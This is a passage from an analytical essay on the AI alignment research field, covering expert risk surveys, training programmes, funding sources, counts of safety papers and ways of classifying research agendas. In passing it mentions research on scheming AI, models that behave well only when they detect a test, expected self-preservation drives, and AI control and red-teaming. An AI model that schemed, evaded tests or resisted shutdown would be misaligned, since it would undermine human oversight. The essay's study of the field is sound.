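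Fifty-one percent of 1,489 is about 760 people, or 4% of those invited, and those who didn't answer may think differently. Sceptics raised similar doubts about the first round in 2016, according to Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they’ve created*. They asked whether the organisers' own concern about extinction had biased the results, and whether the most optimistic researchers had not replied. AI Impacts had contacted everyone who published at two leading conferences the year before, and about a fifth responded. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method, perhaps partly because the organisation described it too briefly. Her team checked for bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the sample's make-up, but within each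 group, worried people could still have been more likely to reply.

The wording of the questions is at least as serious a problem. In the 2023 round, the share of respondents who gave a bad outcome at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. In the newest round, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date moved to 2098. Their answers to such similar questions were 56 years apart, so they may not have a settled view about extinction either. After the 2023 round, headlines reported the median as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey.

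O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how unsure they are. When respondents could name any worry, only 3.4% of the coded answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

The 3.4% figure slightly understates how common the concern was, because the coders put "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) in separate categories. Up to about 8% of answers touched on something an alignment researcher would recognise. With 51 categories, no single worry could score very high. But the ranking is consistent with AI Impacts' data, in which 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. As Portfolio also points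 out, a researcher can believe there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still think mostly about other things most days.

Answers to Field's survey formed two clusters, which offer one possible explanation for why experts disagree. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted artificial general intelligence soon averaged 3.4 for the claim that people can always turn their AIs off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

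The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with alignment ideas. Sixty-three percent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that just 21% had heard of it.) Field concludes that communication should start with the basic concepts. That assumes ignorance causes the lack of concern, but the reverse could easily be true, since people seldom study a danger they don't believe in.

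The survey provides little evidence about safety researchers, who made up 9% of respondents and came mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to. All nine of their published average scores are multiples of one-seventh, so the averages probably come from seven people.

Newer polls are smaller still. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that improves itself. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% considered it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk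 at 60 to 80%, others considered it low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to say.

High estimates of AI risk alone don't separate alignment researchers from their colleagues. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. This is a stronger claim than the AI Impacts median, which has no deadline and includes disempowerment. Still, about half of the respondents to a survey of general AI conferences and journals gave a catastrophe at least a one-in-ten chance, and 72% wanted more safety research. If such beliefs were enough to make people change careers, alignment would be one of the largest parts of AI. People also have to believe that they personally can help, and they have to find a way into the field.

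### The training route

Many newcomers enter the field through a training programme. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Transformer reported in December 2025 that applications had risen roughly twentyfold in three years, and that a place was nearly as hard to get as one at Harvard. ARENA is another such programme. Graduates can apply to nonprofits, companies or donors, and publish on the field's own forums, without joining a university department.

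A twentyfold rise in applications is strong evidence of interest, but it does not mean twenty times as many researchers, because their number depends on places, mentors and money. The rise also does not show why people applied. ChatGPT appeared near the beginning of the period, AI salaries rose, and safety became a "super, super hot topic", as Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer. Some applicants surely feared extinction, and others may have wanted an interesting job in a growing industry.

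Mentors probably influence the variety of research more than applicants do. A trainee with a few months to produce a first result will usually work on something the mentor already understands. If programmes admit more people under the same mentors, existing approaches gain staff but few new ones begin. Programmes would need mentors with different ideas, or funders willing to support graduates who leave their mentor's agenda, for a larger workforce to produce more approaches.

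According to Transformer, a small, close-knit group of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for many of the programmes. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. Federal agencies in the United States have shown little interest in alignment research, so applicants rejected by these donors have few alternatives.

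### Insularity and speed

Transformer argues that the result is an intellectual bubble. Researchers, funders and company staff live and work in the same few places, mainly London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and many are friends or couples, so a handful of ideas can dominate. Transformer's main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the exact computations inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and a co-author gave more mundane reasons for the interest: free pizza, students' need for advisers, and funders' need for people to fund.

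Groupthink could also distort results. Transformer cites a team of researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. They warn that people who already expect AI to go rogue may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They also note that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers. The team takes the risk seriously and wants more careful evidence.

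The defence of close networks is that they are fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently hired a team, said that vetting a stranger takes far more work than messaging somebody he already knows. The field was also tiny for years, so its members probably couldn't have avoided knowing one another.

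Speed is useful if researchers find mistakes as quickly as they produce results. A network that hires people it already knows has fewer members who would notice a mistake, and it tends to lose the stubborn dissenters who, in Zollman's model, protect a community. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, once listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding mainstream venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

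People in the field know about the problem. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) told safety researchers to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer to others, and asked what big mistakes the community had made. Transformer's criticism is more credible because its main funder is Coefficient Giving. But the article rests on interviews and examples, and does not show that a more open network would have made more progress in the same time.

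### Distraction from present harms

Critics also object that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI already harms. O'Donovan and colleagues say the science of AI safety has put speculative, long-term dangers ahead of immediate and unequally distributed ones. They want policymakers to focus on harms that already worry the public.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which remained the greater worry.

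That is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed supply of concern. But the experiments measured what people said after reading headlines, and the objection also applies to things that are limited, such as a researcher's career or a legislature's time. Even there, the loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a foundation with roots in effective altruism had not been interested in extinction, it might have spent the money on malaria nets rather than on research into biased algorithms.

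The two kinds of harm are also sometimes hard to separate. In a Delphi study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The five they rated most severe for the next five years included false information and the centralisation of power as well as dangerous capabilities. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in that time, but the study's examples of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, a far lower bar than extinction.

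### Researchers with other motives

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that treating AI safety as a campaign against extinction may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general. To show how broad the field is, they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data. The smallest of their eight categories, undesirable behaviour, included the work on corrigibility and the few papers directly about existential risk.

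The proportions partly reflect how the review searched for papers. Its search terms included "robust", which brings in a great deal of work on noisy data, and it left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the writing on extinction appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the second limitation. The review still establishes that many people work on safety without needing the extinction argument, but a count of published papers cannot show whether the argument has driven others away.

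In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them held both views. They might gladly work on safety but feel out of place in a programme whose members expect the end of the world.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest inclusive definition of safety research, which covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this definition conflicts with how people in the field talk, partly because many of them reserve the word "safety" for catastrophic risks. A narrower definition can be useful, for example to a funder who is worried about extinction and has no particular reason to pay for better handling of noisy data.

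People who join the field for the same reason and learn from the same mentors are likely to miss the same things, which may include useful methods from other disciplines. Safety engineers have long experience with control theory, formal verification and testing systems that must not fail, and some of that could carry over to alignment. Transformer reports a complaint from researchers in natural language processing (NLP) that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing techniques NLP already has.

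## How large the field is and where its effort goes

If fear of extinction leads to more approaches by bringing in people and money, the field should have grown and spread its effort across more approaches. Checking this requires a definition of safety research. One definition gives about 600 technical researchers, while another gives more than 50,000 articles in six years. Nearly all the available counts cover AI safety as a whole, and alignment is a large but ill-defined part of it.

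### Three ways of counting

The most direct way to measure the field's size is to list the organisations that work on AI safety and add up their staff, usually in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time. This method gives about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025, at about 70 organisations. Policy, governance and advocacy add another 100 in 2022 and 500 in 2025.

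The figures for individual organisations, such as 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, are educated guesses from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Some are clearly too low. The list counts ten people at CHAI, but a researcher there put its technical staff at about 18. The list also includes few Chinese groups and leaves out people who study safety at a university or company but don't belong to a safety organisation. Other figures are too high, because some policy centres on the list spend much of their time on unrelated questions.

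Better counting explains part of the growth since 2022. The newer list includes organisations that the older one missed, and it more than doubles the estimate for 2016. It also uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, so DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. That inflates the early years, so the list's growth rate of 21% a year is probably too low.

A second method counts articles. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research output, counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced newer data in 2026, covering 2019 to 2024. It reported 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 altogether. It also counted nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine,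 roughly 10% of AI research, so safety would make up a little under 3%. The apparent rise from 2% may not be real, because ETO also improved its database between the two editions.

ETO deliberately defines safety research broadly, as any research on making AI systems work as intended with few bad side effects. This includes work on handling noisy data, explaining a system's decisions and removing bias. Analysts labelled a set of articles by hand and wrote rules to imitate their judgement. They kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time and trained a classifier on the results. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles under this definition, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. The definition excludes research agendas and tends to exclude papers that mainly reframe a problem, so it probably misses a good deal of agent foundations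 research.

The third count covers papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model classified all 55,794 papers since 2019 by their titles and abstracts, and put 2,328 in the category of papers mainly about the safety of advanced AI. Fairness, truthfulness and ordinary reliability had separate categories. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

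The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences, which had not yet taken place. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers as it did in 2025, and the same share are about safety, the year's total will be around 1,400.

| Method | What it counts | Earlier figure | Latest figure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of safety organisations | Technical FTEs | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) | Researchers outside those organisations |
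| ETO's classifier | English-language articles, broad definition | 45,000 (2018–2023) | About 56,000 (2019–2024) | Forum posts, research agendas, articles only in Chinese |
| Three conferences | Accepted papers, narrow definition | 9 (2019) | 999 (2026, without NeurIPS) | Forum posts, preprints, company reports, workshops |

The methods give different results mostly because they count different people. Fifty-six thousand articles in six years is more than 9,000 a year, far more than 600 researchers could write. Most of the people who wrote them probably study the reliability of ordinary systems and have never thought of themselves as part of the alignment field.

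Between 2022 and 2025, the estimate of technical staff doubled, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose fifteenfold. Some of the growth in papers came from the conferences themselves, which more than doubled in size, and some came from a change in what machine learning researchers study. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Under their rules, an attack on a narrow image classifier counts as reliability research, but an attack on a large language model counts as safety research. As researchers moved from image classifiers to chatbots, similar work was therefore counted as safety research.

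Even so, the growth is too large for labels alone to explain. Silva found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers, close to the rise at the three conferences. Both series rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made language models famous. That timing fits fear and fashion equally well as explanations.

### Where the money comes from

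No complete total exists for spending on AI safety. Philanthropy is the best-documented part, and most of the visible philanthropic funding comes from Coefficient Giving. Transformer reported $205 million for January 2024 to December 2025, or about $107 million a year. This covers policy and training programmes as well as technical research.

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. That figure covers all their causes, and global health has received the largest share of their giving over the years. Their early AI grants included $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017.

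Individual grants have become large. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That is slightly more than the entire best-known government-led alignment fund.

The UK's AI Security Institute runs a fund called the Alignment Project with partners in several countries. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that over £27 million (about $34 million) was available. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, and the department planned a second for the summer. Governments also employ researchers directly. The institute has about 50 technical staff, more than any other organisation on the 2025 list.

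Companies fund outside research on a small scale. OpenAI, for example, provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's money. They must spend more on their own teams, which need salaries at industry rates and a great deal of computing power. The figures above exclude this spending, so philanthropy looks more dominant than it is.

Some funders say they want more variety. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists economics, cryptography and cognitive science among the Alignment Project's subjects, and reports grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI said it contributed partly because today's dominant methods may stop working as systems improve, which is a reason to support several approaches whatever the stakes. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new safety initiatives, seeks founders who will take on problems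 "that no one owns". The funder in the earlier illustration acts the same way once the favourite approaches have enough staff, though a call for founders does not show which projects will get money.

Future alignment budgets may depend heavily on the AI companies whose products worry donors. Stan links a projected $40 billion a year in new giving to the stock market listings of two AI companies. Much of that money could go to other causes, but 1% of it would be $400 million a year, almost four times the recent rate of Coefficient Giving's AI grants.

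Chen (2026) reports in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic had gone public by late November 2026. Chen suspects that donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their wealth in AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. One commenter quoted a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that safety funding would matter less after such a crash because AI would be advancing more slowly.

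This link between markets and donations makes it harder to test whether high stakes increase the field's budget. When AI advances quickly, rising share prices make donors richer, and people worry more about extinction. Donations and fear could then rise together even if neither caused the other.

### How widely the effort is spread

A simple list of approaches gives a tiny one the same weight as a huge one. The effective number of approaches takes their sizes into account. If s1 is the first approach's share of the effort, s2 the second's, and so on, then

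effective number = 1 / (s1² + s2² + … + sn²)

If four approaches each get 25% of the effort, the squared shares add up to 0.25, and the effective number of approaches, which is 1 divided by that sum, is 4. If they get 70, 10, 10 and 10%, the squared shares add up to 0.52, and the effective number is about 1.9. The sum is also the chance that two randomly chosen units of effort belong to the same approach.

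The count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers divides them into 17 subfields. Some are approaches, and others are kinds of testing or areas of risk.

| Subfield | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to mislead a model) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour) | 286 | 12% |
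| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other subfields | 267 | 11% |

The effective number of subfields here is 6.1. It would fall to 5.1 if adversarial robustness and red-teaming, which overlap a good deal, were counted as one. Silva's data give 4.9 for 19 subfields, or 4.1 when the same papers are sorted into seven broad groups. Because the number depends on how subfields are defined, comparisons over time make sense only within one classification scheme.

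Among Silva's seven groups, interpretability and understanding fell from 55.9% of the safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, and agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Three groups that mostly attack, test or constrain models rose from a combined 18% to 60%. The effective number of groups was between 2.6 and 2.8 in 2020 and between 3.1 and 4.4 in 2025, depending on how that 60% divides among the three groups. Effort at these conferences therefore became more evenly spread as the field grew.

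The 2020 percentages come from only 34 papers, so each paper is worth about three percentage points. Silva marks years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable. Agent foundations' share fell from 17.6% of 34 papers to 0.6% of 1,282, but the number of papers went from six to about eight. Researchers at these conferences kept working on the approach at about the same scale while the rest of the field grew. This fits the idea that people rarely drop approaches in a growing field, but it also means that almost none of the new money and people went to this one.

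The two conference counts differ on which subfield was largest in the early years. In the count of three conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's data, interpretability already made up more than half of the safety papers in 2020, probably because Silva classes attacks on narrow image classifiers as reliability research, which excludes much of the early work on robustness. The decline of interpretability in Silva's data is therefore partly a result of that definition. Both counts show that the work on attacking and constraining language models is now large. The count of three conferences also shows newer subjects, such as scheming and dangerous-capability evaluations, growing from almost nothing.

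Papers are also an imperfect measure of effort. METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, which mainly evaluate models, employ about 100 of the 600 technical staff, but dangerous-capability evaluations make up only 55 of the 2,328 papers at the three conferences. AI control, Redwood Research's speciality, accounts for 9. Evaluators often publish their results as reports, and much of the writing on agent foundations appears on forums. An effective number based on staff or money could be quite different, but the list of organisations is too crude to calculate one, because it puts all 40 of Anthropic's researchers under interpretability and about a third of all staff in a miscellaneous category.

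### Who does the work

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a known link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. (The researchers couldn't match the other 45 of that year's 999 papers with a full text because the titles had changed too much.) The share with a link fell from 56% to 16% because the number of papers without one grew faster, from 4 to 804.

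These figures understate the role of safety organisations. The search used a fixed list of names and covered only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements, so it missed perhaps a tenth of the links. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 share by only about two percentage points. The 2019 share is much less certain, since a single paper moves it by 11 points.

Among the papers with a link, the training programme MATS led the most, with 48, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's total is probably too high, because the classifier credited it with some papers that its members only mentored. Companies look more important when every author is counted, with Google DeepMind appearing on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

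Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. Coefficient Giving therefore dominates safety philanthropy, but only about one safety paper in twenty acknowledges it. Transformer's description of a field dependent on a few like-minded donors fits the specialised nonprofits and training programmes better than it fits these conferences.

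Most of the growth came from people with no visible connection to donors who fear extinction, and the share of papers with such a link fell. This suggests that those donors did not pay for most of the growth. The people behind it may have read the same books as the donors and share their fears, or they may have followed the rest of machine learning into language models. Donors may also have influenced them indirectly by making the subject respectable.

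### The divide between safety and ethics research

AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, is the field most closely related to alignment and a possible source of further approaches. Silva found that safety overtook ethics at the ten conferences in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often the two communities work together. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then built a network linking people who had written a paper together, so it shows who collaborates but not who reads or cites whom.

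The main measure is homophily, the share of ties that join two people from the same community. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a tie between the two communities counts once in the total but lowers the score of each community.

Some ties would fall within each community even if people ignored the distinction, so this figure needs a baseline. The three published percentages imply that safety researchers hold about 55% of the ends of all ties. If everyone chose partners at random, homophily would then be about 51% (0.55² + 0.45²). Roytburg and Miller also reshuffled the labels 1,000 times and rewired the network 1,000 times, and the observed figure was well above those in the randomized versions.

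The large gap between 51% and 83% may overstate the separation. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had published on both safety and ethics. The three homophily figures fit together exactly if the network has only two kinds of people, so the calculation must have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. These authors are the most likely to connect the communities.

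The evidence on distance is weaker. Shared co-authors connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But the appendix to Roytburg and Miller's preprint puts the figure for two ethics researchers at 15.0%, so part of the distance evidently comes from a sparse ethics network. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the communities, but random labels gave 52.9%. Most large collaboration networks depend on a few well-connected people in this way.

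The result also depends on a broad definition of safety. When Silva compared the classifications, only 27.3% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers fell in the safety class, while nearly a third fell in reliability and another third in general machine learning. The network is therefore better evidence about the distance between technical reliability research and ethics than about the people who worry about extinction.

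The two fields do differ sharply in what they write about. In Silva's data, 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities. Silva argues that safety research has a narrow idea of whose harm matters, but acknowledges that the definitions contribute to this gap because they classify most work on social bias as ethics. Silva therefore also checked the vocabulary of abstracts regardless of field, and found that only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety.

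The divide may also keep useful methods from spreading. Roytburg and Miller suggest, for example, that interpretability could help with audits for bias.

### Motive and quality

A paper's subject doesn't reliably show why its author wrote it. Silva found only 28 papers, 1.3% of the safety total, on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risks combined, and concluded that research on catastrophic risk is rare. In the count of three conferences, the same four categories had 101 papers, or 4.3%. Both shares are small, but researchers who fear extinction may well work on interpretability or oversight, and they have little reason to mention that fear in an abstract for a machine learning conference. Conversely, a company might pay for red-teaming to avoid bad publicity, and the resulting paper would still count as safety research.

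The figures give only indirect evidence about quality. ETO found that safety articles had an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles, but a mistaken paper can also be widely cited. The three conferences accepted between 20 and 30% of submissions throughout the period, so the growth in safety papers did not come from the conferences sharply lowering their standards. However, reviewers judge papers by the norms of machine learning, which allow researchers to test their own methods on benchmarks they choose themselves.

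Silva's coding of methods gives a rough idea of what this means in practice. Of the safety papers, 93.8% used automated scores as evidence, 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% included an audit. Automated scores take few resources to produce and are easy to repeat, which helps a fast-growing field, but they provide little evidence of how a system behaves in conditions nobody thought to test.

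## How the approaches are classified and where they conflict

The number of approaches to alignment depends on how finely one sorts them. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) list alignment as one of ten problems, alongside others such as economic disruption and geopolitics. Most of them work at Arb Research, which also compiles an annual review of technical safety research. The 2025 edition divides the work into more than 70 research agendas. A foundation choosing between broad causes can sensibly treat alignment as a single problem, but a student looking for a supervisor would find the list of agendas more useful.

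Anyone who claims that high stakes increase the number of competing approaches has to explain how to classify the approaches and whether they really compete. AI debate, a proposal in which two systems argue in front of a human judge, is a good test of a classification rule because the main schemes classify it quite differently.

### Sorting by words, by stage and by access

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Kirchner and colleagues, used an algorithm to group research papers and posts from the Alignment Forum by subject. A language model first turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar numbers. The algorithm, called k-means, then placed each text in the group whose average it most resembled. Kirchner and colleagues had to set the number of groups themselves, so they tried several and chose five, because an extra group improved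 the fit only slightly. They labelled the groups agent alignment (for systems that act in an environment), tool alignment (for systems that turn an input into an output, as language models do), alignment foundations, value alignment and AI governance.

K-means will produce five groups even when the texts form a continuum, which is how Kirchner and colleagues described their own map. The map also ran from older work to newer, so some of the grouping may reflect dates. The method is good at finding people who write alike, but because it relies on vocabulary, it can separate people who are testing the same idea. A paper about training language models by debate would probably be grouped with other work on language models, while a mathematical proof about debate might be grouped with the foundations. The clusters are also out of date, since they predate ChatGPT and most of the papers in the field.

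Approaches could also be classified by citations. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looked for safety research in groups of papers linked by citation. It covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning, but said this was not a complete list. Two teams with the same idea would look unrelated under this method if they never cited each other.

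*Five clusters of alignment researchers*, a forum post, also divides researchers into five groups, but by how they think about AI risk. One group is close to MIRI, considers catastrophe very likely and does work that looks nothing like mainstream machine learning. Another is close to the mainstream and rarely starts from a particular threat model. The groups don't match Kirchner's, and the post describes any such division as "inherently very lossy".

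Ji and colleagues classify alignment work by when it happens in a system's life. Forward alignment means training a system to meet a set of requirements. It consists of learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift, which tries to preserve good behaviour in situations unlike those in the system's training. Backward alignment means checking whether the training worked (assurance) and making rules for how people develop and use the system (governance). The results of the checks change the requirements for the next round of training, so the two halves form a cycle.

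Ji and colleagues preferred this scheme to an older division into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the goal designers write down matches what they want, and inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that goal. The boat in the lagoon was a failure of outer alignment, and the CoinRun program was a failure of inner alignment. Ji and colleagues report complaints that people understood these terms differently and that the division created unnecessary difficulties. Their own categories correspond to things developers do.

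This scheme places debate under scalable oversight, which is part of learning from feedback. That placement reflects debate's usual role of helping a judge give better feedback during training, but it obscures the possibility that an inspector could use the same kind of argument to check a finished system. Ji and colleagues accept that some methods belong in both halves of the cycle. Red-teaming, for example, tests a finished model and also provides examples for training the next one.

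A third way to classify approaches is by what researchers look at. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) divides the field into behavioural methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and representational methods, which examine or change the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. A researcher using a representational method might check whether the network's pattern for "bicycle" is more like its pattern for "unicycle" than its pattern for "giraffe".

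A behavioural test can miss a model that behaves well only on the tested inputs, or only when it detects a test. Representational methods mostly find concepts that researchers already know to look for, and checking all the possible patterns becomes far harder as models grow. Reis and La Cava want developers to combine the two kinds of method, partly because a model trained and tested by similar methods may pass only because they are similar.

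They also think the division is deeper than it needs to be. Many companies keep their models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) private, so outside researchers can study only the models' behaviour. To that extent, the split results from who has access to the weights, and would exist whatever researchers believed about extinction.

Reis and La Cava list debate as a behavioural method, alongside RLHF and output filtering. This classification is useful to outside researchers because it shows that they can study debate without a model's weights. But it obscures the main difference between debate and ordinary feedback, which is that a second AI system does much of the work of finding mistakes.

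### The Shallow review

Arb's annual list, usually called the Shallow review, began in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*. Its compilers wanted people to know how the field was spending its effort before trying to improve it, and complained that there was "no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why". They call the review shallow because they are not specialists in most of its subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

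The review counts agendas, a looser unit than the other schemes use. According to *Methodology*, a page on its website, an agenda may be united only by "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Agendas range from Anthropic's work on circuits, a coherent programme that tries to find the small mechanisms inside a network, to "iterative alignment", in which developers repeatedly adjust a model to improve its outputs. The page calls iterative alignment "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious".

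The 2025 edition covers public technical work from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025. It leaves out policy, misuse and several other subjects. The compilers tried to include early-stage ideas, but admit that they mostly found work on problems that someone can already write a paper about. A list like this will usually miss a new approach in its first year or two.

The review lists debate under "Make AI solve it", alongside weak-to-strong generalisation, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones. Its entry on debate also states the method's underlying assumption, that true claims are ultimately easier to argue for convincingly than false ones. Debate fails if that assumption is wrong, a risk that the labels "behavioural method" and "learning from feedback" don't indicate. However, the review's heading separates debate from work on improving the quality of human feedback,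 which addresses much the same weakness in a different way.

The review's biggest division was between control and understanding in 2024, and is now between black-box methods, which study a model's behaviour, and white-box methods, which examine its internals. These categories still overlap. Steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it is running, is listed under both, as a way to adjust a model in use under black-box methods and as activation engineering under white-box methods.

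The compilers also tried using AI and automatic clustering to rebuild the classification from the papers, but the results "weren't very good". The tools may have been inadequate. It may also be hard to infer a paper's purpose, or the people its author works with, from the text, in which case better tools would help only a little. Software for sorting the links also missed things, so the compilers went through the links again by hand.

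#### Whether the number of agendas is growing

The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The compilers explain the last increase by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." They estimate that the field grows around 20% a year, which would have turned 300 links into 360. Safety papers at the three machine learning conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025, and growth at that rate would have meant 600 links. By either measure, harder searching explains much of the jump. For the 2025 edition, the compilers used software to collect more than 3,000 candidate links.

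The number of agendas cannot be reliably compared across years either. For the 2025 edition, the compilers split some agendas, merged others, and relied less on well-known leaders and more on types of solution. They also let one paper appear in several places, whereas the first edition put each piece of work in a single cluster. Splitting an agenda raises the count even when there are no new ideas. The compilers say the classification is specific to its year.

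Even within a single edition, the effective number of categories, which takes their sizes into account, varies almost tenfold depending on how the work is sorted. The 2025 review lists outputs for 74 agendas under seven main headings, not counting its section on individual companies. Red-teaming has the most outputs, with 57, while debate has six. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) also sorts the agendas by the problem they would help to solve, using a list of 13 problems from a researcher who writes as davidad. It gives the number of agendas that the compilers think would make a difference to each problem if they succeeded.

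| How the review sorts the work | Categories | Measure of size | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agenda | 74 | Listed outputs | 42 |
| By main heading | 7 | Listed outputs | 4.5 |
| By problem | 13 | Agendas tagged | 6.6 |

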